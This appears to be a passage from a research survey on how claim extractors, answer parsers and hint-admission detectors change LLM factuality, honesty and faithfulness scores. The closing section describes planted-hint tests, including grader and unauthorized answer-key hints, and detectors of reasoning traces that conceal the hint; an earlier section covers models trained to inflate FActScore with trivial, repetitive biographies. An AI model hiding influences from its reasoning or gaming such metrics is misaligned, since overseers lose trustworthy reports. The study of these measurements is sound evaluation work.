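| 8 | Both degrees, from Carnegie (now Carnegie Mellon) | Bachelor's in mathematics in 1948 |
| 9 | Both degrees, from Carnegie (now Carnegie Mellon), in 1948 | Master's in mathematics in 1948 |

Suppose GPT-4 had got only the year wrong, and the judge rejects any claim with a false part. The year appears in one of FActScore's nine claims, so the sentence would score 89%. It appears in three of R-ND's nine claims, so the same sentence would score 67%.

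If the year were right but Nash had earned his degrees somewhere else, the scores would swap to 67% with FActScore's prompt and 89% with R-ND, because FActScore's list places the degrees at Carnegie three times and R-ND's only once. A third extractor, taken from a dataset called WiCE, produced only four claims. Two of them contain both the year and the university, so either mistake would lower the score to 50%.

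Neither extractor is consistently stricter. The cost of an error depends on how often the extractor happens to repeat the detail that is wrong.

### The same biographies, six extractors

Wanner and colleagues did this on a larger scale with the biographies that Min and colleagues had released, 500 from each of 12 models, including GPT-4, ChatGPT and several small open models from 2023. They varied only the extractor and kept the texts, the judge and the Wikipedia evidence the same.

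Five of the six extractors were prompts for a language model: FActScore's, WiCE's, one by Chen and colleagues, R-ND, and CoNLL-U, which also gave the model a grammatical analysis of the sentence. The sixth, PredPatt, used grammatical rules to pull out each verb or description with the words attached to it, and a language model then turned these fragments into sentences.

To compare the extractors, Wanner and colleagues consider three properties of a list of claims:

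- Coherence: the source sentence supports every claim on the list.
- Coverage: the list leaves out nothing that the sentence says.
- Atomicity: no claim on the list could be split further.

The paper illustrates coherence, coverage and atomicity with a deliberately odd sentence that calls Charles Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. A list of claims extracted from it would lack coherence if it also called him a dancer, coverage if it included only "mathematician", and atomicity if it kept "French mathematician" as a single claim. "Charles Babbage was French" is false but still coherent, because the sentence says it, and leaving it off the list would hide an error from the judge.

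Their measure of extractor quality, DecompScore, is the average number of claims per biography that the source sentence supports. "Supported" here means only that the claim follows from what the model wrote. FActScore then checks the claim against Wikipedia. The figures below are averages over the 12 models.

| Extractor | Claims per biography | DecompScore | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-ND | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0% |
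| Chen and colleagues | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1% |
| CoNLL-U | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8% |
| WiCE | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0% |

R-ND found more than twice as many claims as WiCE, yet both gave an average FActScore of 33.0%. The score should stay the same if an extractor splits supported and unsupported material equally finely. But for individual models, replacing WiCE with R-ND on the same texts changed the scores. GPT-4's fell from 54.8% to 51.1%, while that of Alpaca 13B, a small open model, rose from 35.1% to 38.9%. This reduced GPT-4's lead from 19.7 points to 12.2.

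Apart from PredPatt, the extractors produced average scores within 2.3 points of each other, and all five ranked GPT-4 first and ChatGPT second. WiCE swapped two pairs of lower-ranked models, but their scores were within half a point of each other, so the swaps could easily be noise.

When PredPatt extracted the claims, GPT-4 ranked third, behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B. PredPatt often produced claims that were not in the text. From the Nash sentence it extracted "The bachelor possessed a master's degree", and from a mention of civil rights it extracted "Rights are civil". A judge will probably find no support for such claims in Wikipedia, which lowers the score of the model that wrote the biography. Only 83% of the claims that PredPatt extracted from GPT-4's biographies followed from the source sentence, compared with 94% for Alpaca 65B, so the extractor's mistakes lowered GPT-4's score more.

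Wanner and colleagues recommend removing any claim that the source sentence doesn't support before checking the rest. When they did this, the average score rose for every extractor, by 2.6 to 4.2 points.

Much of that rise may have come from refusals rather than from extraction errors. FActScore normally excludes refusals, but Wanner and colleagues ran their extractors on them too. ChatGPT had declined about 16% of the requests. With FActScore's own prompt, it scored 52.2%, well below the automated score of 60.4% that Min and colleagues had reported. After the filter, its score rose to 59.9%. A refusal contains no facts about the person, so the filter probably removed most of the claims extracted from these replies. The three Alpaca models never declined, and their scores were within a point of the published ones before the filter and within 1.5 points after it.

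### Examples matter more than instructions

The FActScore prompt and the prompt by Chen and colleagues contain the same worked examples but different instructions. FActScore's instruction is to break the sentence into independent facts, while Chen and colleagues' is to split the sentence as much as possible and add nothing. The change in instructions made almost no difference. The two prompts produced identical claims for the Nash sentence, and their average claim counts differed by 0.3 per biography.

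R-ND's instruction is about as brief as FActScore's, and its prompt uses the same example sentences. But Wanner and colleagues broke those sentences down by hand, following Bertrand Russell's idea that complex facts consist of simple ones, each about a property of one thing or a relation between two things. For example, they split an astronaut's date of birth into separate claims for the day, the month and the year. With these examples, the model extracted about a third more claims.

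The number of examples seemed to matter little. When Wanner and colleagues cut FActScore's fixed examples from seven to one, the extractor returned 1.3 more claims per biography and the average score barely changed. A paper that quotes its extraction instruction but not its examples omits the part of the prompt that appears to have the larger effect. These results all come from one extraction model, GPT-3.5, and newer models may follow instructions more closely.

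R-ND has the highest DecompScore, but the measure rewards quantity. A list of claims can score higher by restating a fact in slightly different words, as R-ND's does with the year of Nash's degrees. Metropolitansky and Larson leave atomicity out of their criteria because splitting has no natural stopping point. An extractor could go on to derive "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists" from the claim that California banned plastic bags. They also cite evidence that finer splitting doesn't reliably improve fact-checking.

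### Restoring context

Decontextualizing a claim makes it clearer but also adds information to it. If "He was a director" becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", a judge may reject the new claim because of the decade rather than the profession.

In *DNDSCORE*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) tested several ways of combining sentence splitting with restoring context on the same 6,000 biographies. They split sentences with R-ND and restored context with Molecular Facts, a method by Gunjal and Durrett in which a model first lists what is ambiguous in a text and then rewrites the text to resolve it. They ran the two steps in both orders and also wrote a single prompt, DnD, that returns each claim in a short and a rewritten form.

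Then they varied the judge's input. FActScore's judge gets the claim and the Wikipedia evidence. In their alternative, DnDScore, the judge also gets some context and is instructed to check only the short claim. Average scores ranged from 33.00% to 61.51%.

| Claims to check | Judge sees the claim alone | Judge also sees context |
|---|---|---|
| Split only | 33.00% | 41.53% with the original sentence; 46.44% with the rewritten claim |
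| Split, then rewrite | 45.97% | |
| Rewrite, then split | 44.60% | 61.51% with the rewritten sentence |
| DnD, short form | 35.92% | 51.60% with the rewritten claim |
| DnD, rewritten form | 47.70% | |

The order of the steps accounts for very little of this range. When the judge saw only the claims, splitting first gave 45.97% and rewriting first gave 44.60%, a gap of 1.4 points. Restoring context had a much larger effect, raising the score from 33.00% to 45.97%.

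Giving the judge context had an effect of similar size or larger. The same claims from "rewrite, then split" scored 44.60% alone and 61.51% with context, a rise of 16.9 points. The 61.51% is also far above the 46.44% for claims split first, but that gap can't be attributed to the order of the steps, because the judge saw a whole rewritten sentence in the first case and a single rewritten claim in the second.

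Some of the new verdicts are clearly better. The judge rejected "She has appeared in several television series" but accepted the claim once it named Susan Sarandon. Added context can also expose an error. The judge accepted a claim that "she" wrote for the school's newspaper, then rejected it when the rewritten version named the journalist Nikole Hannah-Jones and Wesleyan University.

Rewriting can introduce mistakes too. One rewritten claim gave the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera the real name of a different wrestler, and the judge rejected the true statement that Guerrera had begun a wrestling career. DnDScore labeled the statement correctly because its judge checked the short claim and used the longer rewritten one only as background.

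When the judge received context for DnD's short claims, however, 16.5% of the verdicts changed from false to true and only 0.5% changed from true to false. The judge may have been rejecting many true claims because the claims didn't make clear whom they were about. But the context comes from the model under test, and a claim extracted from a sentence nearly always follows from that sentence. A judge that treats the context as evidence will therefore nearly always approve the claim, even if it is false. This seems a real risk here because the judge was a model with only 7 billion parameters. People would have to check a sample of the changed verdicts to estimate how many were improvements.

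The paper describes the ranking of the 12 models as consistent across settings. In its detailed results, however, adding context to the setting with claims from "rewrite, then split" dropped ChatGPT from second place to fourth and cut GPT-4's lead over Alpaca 65B from 7.4 points to 0.4.

Metropolitansky and Larson propose a more direct test of whether a claim has enough context. They write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence on each version separately, and compare the verdicts. If the verdicts differ, the missing context matters. For example, "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but if Smith was talking only about electric vehicles, a search may turn up his opposition to regulation in other fields.

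They applied the test to four extractors that restore context: SAFE, VeriScore, DnD and their own method, Claimify. With evidence from Google, between 11.5% and 13.0% of each extractor's claims got a different verdict in the fuller version. Another 8% to 10% were supported in both versions, but the evidence found for the shorter claim didn't support the fuller one. For example, a search for "Miller has been described as an architect" might find a building designer, when the original sentence was about Stephen Miller and immigration policy. Some of the changed verdicts probably reflect chance differences between searches. The four extractors' results were so similar that this test gives little reason to prefer one over another.

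### Which sentences produce claims

The extractors differ much more in which sentences they use. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators mark whether each sentence in the Copilot answers contained a factual claim, and 63% of those in the final sample did. They then ran all the extractors on the same sentences with GPT-4o.

| Extractor | Share of sentences with a factual claim that it used | Share of sentences without one that it skipped | Claims extracted |
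|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | 99.6% | 2.7% | 27,717 |
| SAFE | 99.5% | 6.5% | 22,786 |
| Claimify | 93.9% | 88.3% | 12,406 |
| VeriScore | 67.8% | 97.9% | 7,420 |

SAFE extracted claims from nearly every sentence, whether or not it contained a fact. VeriScore almost never extracted claims from sentences without a factual claim, but it also skipped about a third of the sentences that had one. From 100 typical sentences in these answers, SAFE would use about 97 and VeriScore about 44, so a VeriScore result would depend on fewer than half of the sentences.

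The choice of extractor can change a comparison between models. Suppose two models each make 40 factual claims, 36 of them correct, and the second model adds 20 lines of advice. An extractor that skips advice gives both models 90%. If an extractor turns each line of advice into a claim and the judge finds no evidence for any of them, the second model scores 60% (36 of 60), even though it made no more false claims than the first.

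The full version of SAFE may be more selective than the table suggests, because Metropolitansky and Larson describe running its extraction and rewriting prompts but don't mention its relevance check. VeriScore's low coverage is also partly due to a difference in definitions. Song and colleagues ask for a specific event or state, while the annotators looked for any objectively verifiable statement.

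Counting sentences does not reveal omissions within them, so Metropolitansky and Larson also broke sentences into smaller pieces of information and checked which ones the claims covered. For "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", a good extractor should keep both numbers and drop "iconic". VeriScore covered 56.1% of the verifiable pieces. SAFE covered 87.4%, but it also covered about three quarters of the unverifiable ones.

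Claimify falls between these extremes because it selects content in a separate step. First, a model checks whether a sentence has any verifiable content and removes any unverifiable parts. Next, it looks for ambiguity. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the surrounding text shows which meaning is intended, the model rewrites the sentence to match. If not, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any part that was clear. Finally, a model splits what remains into claims, with inferred details in square brackets.

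Discarding ambiguous sentences prevents the judge from checking a claim the writer may not have meant. It also removes those sentences from the denominator of the precision score, so they don't lower the model's precision.

Claimify agreed with the annotators on 91.8% of sentences, compared with 79.0% for VeriScore and 65.0% for SAFE. Extracting from every sentence would have scored 63%. Claimify's advantage calls for some caution because one of the paper's two authors was also an annotator and settled the disagreements, and Claimify's criteria for a verifiable claim closely match the annotation guidelines. This is less of a concern when comparing SAFE with VeriScore, since the authors designed neither.

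### Repeated and trivial claims

A factual claim can be checkable and still deserve little credit. A model asked for a biography could write "Biden is a human" ten times and score 100%. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how far this could go in *CORE* by training models to write uninformative, repetitive biographies. They wrote examples for five people, had the small open model Mistral 7B produce more in the same style, and trained Mistral and the much older GPT-2 on the results.

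Mistral's ordinary biographies got a FActScore of 54.0%, while its repetitive ones got 78.0% and its uninformative ones 83.0%. GPT-2, a model from 2019, got 82.2% with uninformative biographies, far more than Mistral got with its ordinary ones. Despite its extra steps, SAFE also scored Mistral's uninformative biographies higher than its ordinary ones, at 84.8% compared with 61.7%.

CORE is a filter that runs between claim extraction and the judge. It gives each claim a weight, w, for how informative it is, and keeps the set of claims with the greatest total weight:

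maximize Σ wᵢxᵢ, with xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i implies claim j or the reverse

Here xᵢ is 1 if the filter keeps claim i and 0 otherwise. The condition removes repetition, because the filter can't keep two claims if one follows from the other. Another condition requires a set share of the kept claims to follow from the source text.

The weight is the negative logarithm of the claim's probability given a list of facts true of almost anyone, such as that the person exists or breathes. With natural logarithms, a claim with a probability of 90% gets a weight of about 0.1, and one with 1% gets about 4.6. The filter drops claims that follow directly from the list.

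| Mistral's biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |

With the filter, the ordinary biographies scored higher. Jiang and colleagues found the same ranking with other extractors and in other subjects. Changing the model that decides whether one claim implies another made little difference, and the resulting scores had correlations of at least 0.98.

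The filter also changes the scores of ordinary texts. It lowered the score of Mistral's ordinary biographies by 0.4 points under SAFE, but that of its ordinary medical answers by 12.1 points, from 83.4% to 71.3%. This is probably because it tends to give more weight to specific claims than to the easier claims they imply, and specific claims are more likely to be wrong. The filter would probably keep the last claim in FActScore's list for the Nash sentence and drop most of the claims that build up to it. A wrong year would then remove much more than a ninth of the score.

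CORE also shows how much repetition ordinary extractors produce. In the DnDScore study, Wanner and colleagues applied CORE to R-ND's claims, which cut the average from 43.5 claims per biography to 24.0 but barely changed the score, from 33.00% to 32.27%. With the order "rewrite, then split", the score fell more, from 44.60% to 40.89%. When rewriting comes first, it inserts a phrase such as "the American filmmaker" into one sentence after another, and the extractor makes a new claim from it each time. These repeated claims are usually true, so they raise the score.

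### Older texts and newer extractors

Both studies by Wanner and colleagues used biographies from 2023 models, most of which got a large share of their facts wrong. Their results may not carry over to current models. Suppose an extractor cuts supported material r times as finely as unsupported material. A true precision of p then becomes

rp ÷ (rp + 1 − p)

With r = 1.2, a score of 50% rises to 54.5%, while a score of 95% rises only to 95.8%. Uneven splitting should therefore matter less for accurate models, although the gaps between their scores are also smaller. Missing context could matter more for these models, because if a judge rejects true claims when it can't tell whom they are about, a model that makes more true claims can have more of them rejected.

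The metrics are still in use, sometimes with new components. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster alternative, starts from VeriScore, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5. Changing the model changes the extractor, even if the prompt stays the same. When Song and colleagues trained a small open model to imitate GPT-4's extraction, the two models produced exactly the same claim in only 43.7% of the 300 pairs the researchers compared.

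VeriScore reports F1@K, but papers that use it set the target K differently. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims extracted from the models' responses in each subject area. *Only Say What You Know* sets it to the median number of supported claims, which is lower whenever models make mistakes. For example, if the median in a subject area is 30 extracted claims and 20 supported claims, a response with 15 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.60 under the first definition and 0.75 under the second.

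## Fixed answers read by different parsers

Multiple-choice and short-answer tests don't need a claim extractor, but models tend to surround the answer with explanation, so a parser has to find it. Re-scoring the same stored replies with different parsers shows how much the parser affects the score.

### Ways to read an answer

A parser with a strict pattern accepts only the format specified in the prompt. If the model is told to finish with "Final answer: B", the parser looks for "Final answer:" and takes what follows. It seldom picks up the wrong text, but it finds nothing when the model writes "So I'd go with B".

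A loose pattern accepts several phrasings and usually tries them in a fixed order. In *ABCD* (2026), the parser for MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with up to ten options, looks for the last "answer is", then the last "Answer:", then the text of one of the options, and otherwise takes the last sentence of the reply. If the model gave no answer, the script picks an option at random. With ten options, a random pick is right a tenth of the time, so on average this rule gives slightly higher scores than marking missing answers wrong.

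Loose patterns can match words that aren't answers. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) parses multiple-choice replies, including replies to TruthfulQA, with five patterns and a fallback that takes the first letter after "answer" or "correct". The fallback returns O for "The correct option is B" because O is the first letter of "option". The small model GPT-4o-mini also parses every reply, and the patterns' result is used only when GPT-4o-mini returns nothing.

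Some parsers ignore wording and take the last number or letter in the reply. This works if the model stops once it has answered. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) warns that a match found without an answer marker may not be the model's answer, although a manual check of its mathematics results found no such errors.

A judge model handles unexpected wording better. It can extract the answer for a script to compare, or it can be given the correct answer and decide whether the reply agrees. The results depend heavily on which model is the judge. On TruthfulQA, *BERT-as-a-Judge* found that a strict pattern agreed with the reference labels on 92.5% of replies. Qwen-3 14B agreed on 98.9% as a judge, but the much smaller Qwen-3 0.6B agreed on only 54.5%.

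The remaining method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options, so it needs no parser and there is no stored reply to re-score. Verma compared this method with written answers on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question. Qwen3-14B scored 77.20% when a parser read its written answers, and 75.80% when a script compared probabilities after a plain prompt with five worked examples.

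When the script put the questions in a chat template and compared probabilities at the first position of the reply, the score fell to 21.10%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The method assumes the reply starts with the answer letter, but with that template it often didn't. The same mismatch produced a gap of 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so no single correction would work for every model. On TruthfulQA, the models in *BERT-as-a-Judge* averaged 33.2% when scored by option probabilities and 51.6% when they wrote their answers.

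### One reply, three answers

Suppose a test asks how much a customer pays for 12 pens at $3 each with $6 off, and tells the model to put its answer after four hash signs. The model replies:

```
12 × 3 = 36
Taking off the $6 discount leaves $30.
#### 30
That is a saving of $6.
```

Three rules like the ones that Verma tested give three different answers:

| Rule | Answer it reads |
|---|---|
| Strict: the number after the hash signs | 30 |
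| Last number in the reply | 6 |
| Loose: "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign; otherwise the last number | 36 |

Only the strict rule gives the right result here. If the model had left out the hash signs and the last line, the strict rule would have found nothing and the last-number rule would have given the right result.

Rules like these produced the wide gap in Verma's comparison of three parsers, which all read the same Qwen3-8B replies to GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems:

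| Rule | Marked correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Strict | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Loose | 720 | 54.59% |

The last-number rule gained 33 answers over the strict rule because some replies continued after the marker or gave their final value later. The loose rule lost answers because its patterns matched steps in the working. It uses the last number only when no pattern matches, so early matches must account for all of the answers, at least 472, that it lost to the last-number rule. A rule that accepts more formats can therefore give a model a lower score than a rule that accepts only one.

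Verma doesn't conclude that taking the last number is the best rule in general, and nobody compared the three results with a human reading of the replies. A rule's name may also not be enough to identify it. In another run with the same model, problems and reply-length limit, Verma reports a "strict accuracy" of 92.04%, about four points above the strict rule's score here.

Any test that extracts answers from free text can give the same replies different scores, depending on the parser. The gap on GSM8K shouldn't be the same size on honesty tests, though, because worked maths solutions are full of numbers that a loosely written pattern can mistake for the answer, while replies to multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions contain fewer stray letters. A misread letter on TruthfulQA also makes a model appear to endorse a popular misconception, whereas a misread number on GSM8K makes it look bad at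 arithmetic.

### Separating reasoning from the answer

Reasoning models usually put markers around their reasoning, and a script keeps only the text after the closing marker. This fails if the reply ends before that marker, leaving the script with either an empty answer or unfinished reasoning to search.

Verma ran Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode with a limit of 256 tokens. On average the model used all 256 on reasoning and none on an answer, yet it scored 8.4%. The parser must have taken the correct numbers from the unfinished reasoning, and some of them may have been intermediate results that happened to match.

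Without markers, the parser has to work out which statement is final. *LogicSkills* (2026), a test of formal logic, uses a language model to extract answers. GPT-4o checked 100 of the extractions and flagged five. A person reviewed those five and 10 of the 95 that GPT-4o had passed, and found one clear error and one doubtful case. In the clear error, the model being tested had revised part of its answer midway and the extractor kept the old version. These results give an accuracy of 98% to 99%, but the estimate relies mostly on GPT-4o to detect errors, because the person didn't review the other 85 extractions.

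*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) proposes Answer Regeneration, an extra step that prompts the model to restate its final answer so that a script can read it easily. This method beat handwritten rules in benchmark scores and human evaluation, and it handled inconsistent or incomplete replies better. Larger models also outranked smaller ones under this method, which the paper counts as a merit, but this is weak evidence because a parser shouldn't be judged by whether it produces the expected ranking.

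Regeneration can also supply an answer that the model had not given, if the original reply stopped before reaching one. That may be acceptable in a test of knowledge, but in an honesty test it could turn a reply that declined to choose into a definite claim.

### Failure rates by model

*BERT-as-a-Judge* covers 36 models and 15 tests. Every prompt included an instruction to end with "Final answer:" followed by the answer, and the parser searched for that phrase. On the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, 20 of the 36 models had a parse failure rate of 0.0%. Five had rates above 5%, and the smallest model, SmolLM-2 with 135 million parameters, reached 98.3%.

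To measure how much these failures affected the scores, the researchers compared the parser's scores with labels from a large judge model, which matched human labels on 97.5% of a sample. They separated the points lost because the parser found no answer from the change in score caused by comparing an answer wrongly with the correct one.

| Model | Unparsed, TruthfulQA | Unparsed, MATH | TruthfulQA points lost to unparsed replies | Change in TruthfulQA score from faulty matching |
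|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 66.3% | 54.1% | 16.3 | −12.7 |
| Llama-3 3B | 16.9% | 20.2% | 8.7 | −7.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.3% | 18.5% | 1.0 | −21.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.0% | 92.1% | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.0% | 6.1% | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.0% | 5.2% | 0.0 | +0.2 |

A model that rarely breaks the required answer format on one test may often break it on another. Llama-3 70B followed the format on TruthfulQA but failed to on 92.1% of the problems in MATH, a difficult mathematics test.

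The failure rate also leaves out much of the scoring error. On TruthfulQA, the parser failed to find an answer in 0.0% of Qwen-3 14B's replies, but it still lowered the model's score by 10.3 points. Llama-3 8B lost 21.8 points to faulty matching and fell eight places in the ranking. Even bold type around the answer letter can make an exact comparison fail.

The table can also be used to estimate how many unparsed replies were correct. The parser couldn't read 16.9% of Llama-3 3B's replies, which lowered its score by 8.7 points, so about half of those replies were correct. For EuroLLM 1.7B, about a quarter were correct. Marking all unparsed replies wrong therefore understated both models' performance, by different amounts.

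*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report that shares an author with *BERT-as-a-Judge*, found that misread answers can reverse a ranking. Qwen-3-32B scored 79% on MMLU when a pattern parser read its answers, 84% when a model judge did, and 85% when people did. Gemma-3-27B scored higher than Qwen with the pattern parser, but lower with both the judge and the people.

### Failure rates by language

Parsers written for English can fail badly on replies in other languages. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) introduces BenchHub, a collection of existing benchmarks in English, Korean and other languages. Its prompts ask models to put the final answer in a box, using a typesetting command common in mathematics. Gemma-3-4B failed to do so in 97.99% of its Korean replies and 13.33% of its English ones.

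The researchers then improved the rules for finding unboxed answers in Korean and rescored the stored replies. Gemma's failure rate fell to 1.14%, and OLMo-3 7B's fell from 66.77% to 14.81%. Another table in the paper lists 43.40% of Gemma's Korean replies as unread, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The rankings barely changed, with a correlation of 0.99 between the old and new versions, and most of the small difference came from Gemma's position.

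In mathematics tests, a parser can misread the number itself. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, studied MGSM, which consists of 250 school problems in English and ten other languages. A widely used parser for this test finds the word for "answer" in the relevant language, deletes commas, takes the last number, and removes any zeros after a decimal point. In French, two thousand can be written as "2.000", and the parser returns 2 because it treats the full stop as a decimal point and strips the zeros.

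Peter and colleagues replaced it with a parser that takes the last number in the reply and handles such separators. On the original questions, the new parser made these differences:

| Model and language | Old parser | New parser |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5, French | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, French | 82.4% | 91.2% |
| Gemma3 27B, French | 86.8% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V3, French | 91.2% | 91.2% |
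| Gemma3 27B, Bengali | 45.2% | 86.4% |

In French, Gemma3 27B beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4.4 points with the old parser but trailed it by 1.2 points with the new one. The change in Bengali was large because Gemma often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals, which the new parser converts one for one.

The parser caused only part of the apparent gap between languages. Mistranslated questions caused much of the rest. The first results made GPT-5 look much worse at mathematics in French than in English, but after the researchers fixed both problems, it scored 98.4% in French and 99.6% in English.

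Multiple-choice honesty and safety tests avoid problems with number formats, but a parser must still find the answer in a response written in the local language. BenchHub's Korean collection includes KoBBQ, a test of social bias. A parser that misses Korean phrasing could distort a bias score as easily as a knowledge score.

### Failure rates by length

Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) tested in *CAVEWOMAN* whether terse answers from models could save money. They asked eight models to reason in full sentences and then to answer in progressively more clipped styles. On the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, Gemma-4-E4B scored 36.5% with full sentences and 71.9% in a telegraphic style that left out words such as "the" and "of".

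Most of that gain came from the parser, which found an answer in 49% of the full replies and 88% of the telegraphic ones. Dividing each score by its parse rate puts accuracy on parsed answers at about 74% for the full replies and 82% for the telegraphic ones. The apparent gain of 35 points shrinks to about 7, and even that may partly reflect which questions the parser could read.

The effect varied enough between models to change their ranking. Qwen2.5-VL-7B led Gemma by 26 points with full sentences and trailed it by 5 in the telegraphic style. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also gained more than 12 points each on these questions. Adeyemi and colleagues don't credit any of these gains to the models. They count a terse style as improving accuracy only where the parser could read at least 95% of the full replies.

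The models wrote new text in each style, so the replies differed in more than length. The token limit was 400 for full replies and 300 for telegraphic ones. A model that reasons at length can hit the limit before it reaches the answer line, which may explain many of the failures.

### Is a badly formatted answer a wrong answer?

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* counts an answer as wrong if the parser can't extract it. It argues that the failure partly reflects how well a model follows instructions in the language of the test, which is part of what the test should measure. Gemma-3-4B followed the same prompt instruction far more often in English than in Korean.

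*EuroLLM-22B* and *BERT-as-a-Judge* take the opposite view. Both accept that following a format is a real skill, but argue that separate tests should measure it so that it doesn't distort scores for knowledge or reasoning. *EuroLLM-22B* objects only where the formatting differences are minor, such as bold or italic type. Both papers would use a judge model to read awkwardly formatted replies. A third option is to drop unreadable replies from the total.

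How much this matters depends on the parser. A strict parser can reject many correct answers, as happened with Llama-3 3B, while a good one may reject few. In a manual check of 160 replies that BenchHub's improved Korean parser had failed on, only 2 contained a valid answer. The rest had irrelevant explanations, repeated options or no answer. Counting such replies as wrong is reasonable in a knowledge test, but Gemma's original failure rate of 97.99% mostly measured whether the model used the box.

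Evaluators can also score accuracy and instruction following separately, as *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* does. Phi-3-mini-128k and Phi-4-reasoning followed instructions about equally well, at 96.6% and 96.2%, but their accuracy was 35.8% and 72.2%. A single combined score would not show that the models differed mainly in accuracy.

The case for counting format failures as wrong is weaker for honesty scores, because a model that puts its answer letter in bold hasn't made a false statement. Yet the strict parser in *BERT-as-a-Judge* scored Llama-3 8B 22.8 points lower on truthfulness than the reference labels did. A buyer who needs output in a fixed format has reason to care about format failures, but they don't make the model less honest.

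Dropping the failures is also hard to defend, because some unreadable replies are evidence about honesty. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with "I don't know enough to choose". Counting this reply as wrong penalizes the model for admitting ignorance, and dropping it leaves the admission out of the results. Picking an option at random, as *ABCD* does, attributes to the model an answer it declined to give. Dropping vague replies would also raise the score of a model that became vague only on questions where it would otherwise repeat a misconception.

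A better approach is to give such replies their own category. The grading prompt for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. *Probing Memes in LLMs* uses this prompt with GPT-4.1 as the judge, but a parser first removes everything except the text after "Answer:". If a model writes "I'm not sure about this. Answer: 1912", the judge receives only "1912". It can still grade the year correctly, but a test of whether models admit uncertainty would need the sentence that was removed.

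Parsing errors also distort hint tests, which compare a model's answers with and without a planted hint. If the parser picks up the hinted letter from a sentence that merely discusses it, the answer appears to have changed when it didn't. The case then enters the denominator of the hint acknowledgement rate, and the model may seem to have concealed an influence that the hint never had. If either reply can't be parsed, it is unclear whether the case belongs in the denominator.

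## Fixed reasoning traces and three detectors of admitted hints

When a model switches to the hinted answer in a hint test, a detector checks whether the model's written reasoning, or trace, admits the hint. Young ran three detectors on the same traces from 10,276 such switches. They classified 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of the traces as admitting the hint.

### Planting the hint

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the experiment that produced these traces. The 12 open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA. A random draw picked one wrong option per question, and every hint for that question pointed to it. The detector comparison covers five kinds of hint:

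- Sycophancy: a Stanford professor believes this option is right.
- Consistency: the model chose this option in an earlier conversation.
- Metadata: tags in the prompt give this option as the answer key.
- Grader: the automated grading system expects this option.
- Unethical: this option comes from unauthorized access to the answer key.

The models switched to the hinted option in about a third of the hinted runs.

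Some of these switches may have nothing to do with the hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that models changed their answers 1% to 5% of the time through randomness or sensitivity to the prompt. If such a change lands on the hinted option, a trace that gives other reasons is accurate, but the test counts it as concealment. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. It also keeps only questions that the model first answered correctly, whereas Young's rule includes switches from one wrong answer to another.

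### How the detectors work

The simplest detector is a list of 38 text patterns, such as "stanford professor", "previous conversation" and "string match". A trace passes if it matches any pattern for its kind of hint. The comparison uses only 34 of the patterns, because the other four are for a sixth hint, which reordered the options and was left out.

The next detector applies the same patterns first, then sends every unmatched trace to a panel of three language models (GLM-5, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash), which decides by majority vote. The panel cannot overturn a pattern match, so it can only add to the number of traces that pass.

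The remaining detector prompts Claude Sonnet 4 to judge, for every trace, whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the model used it as a reason for its answer. A trace fails if it mentions the hint only to dismiss it or to check it independently. The panel received the same prompt, so the combined detector requires a trace to show reliance on the hint unless the trace matches a pattern, in which case mentioning the hint is enough.

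The table compares the combined detector with Sonnet. The last two columns count the traces that only one of them passed.

| Hint | Cases | Patterns and panel | Sonnet | Kappa | Only patterns and panel | Only Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 | 883 | 2 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 | 267 | 52 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 | 151 | 297 |
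| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 | 313 | 230 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 | 432 | 141 |
| All | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% | 0.28 | 2,046 | 722 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On sycophancy hints, the detectors agreed on 56.5% of traces. Two detectors that passed 97.3% and 53.9% of traces at random would agree on 53.7%, so kappa is (56.5 − 53.7) ÷ (100 − 53.7), or 0.06.

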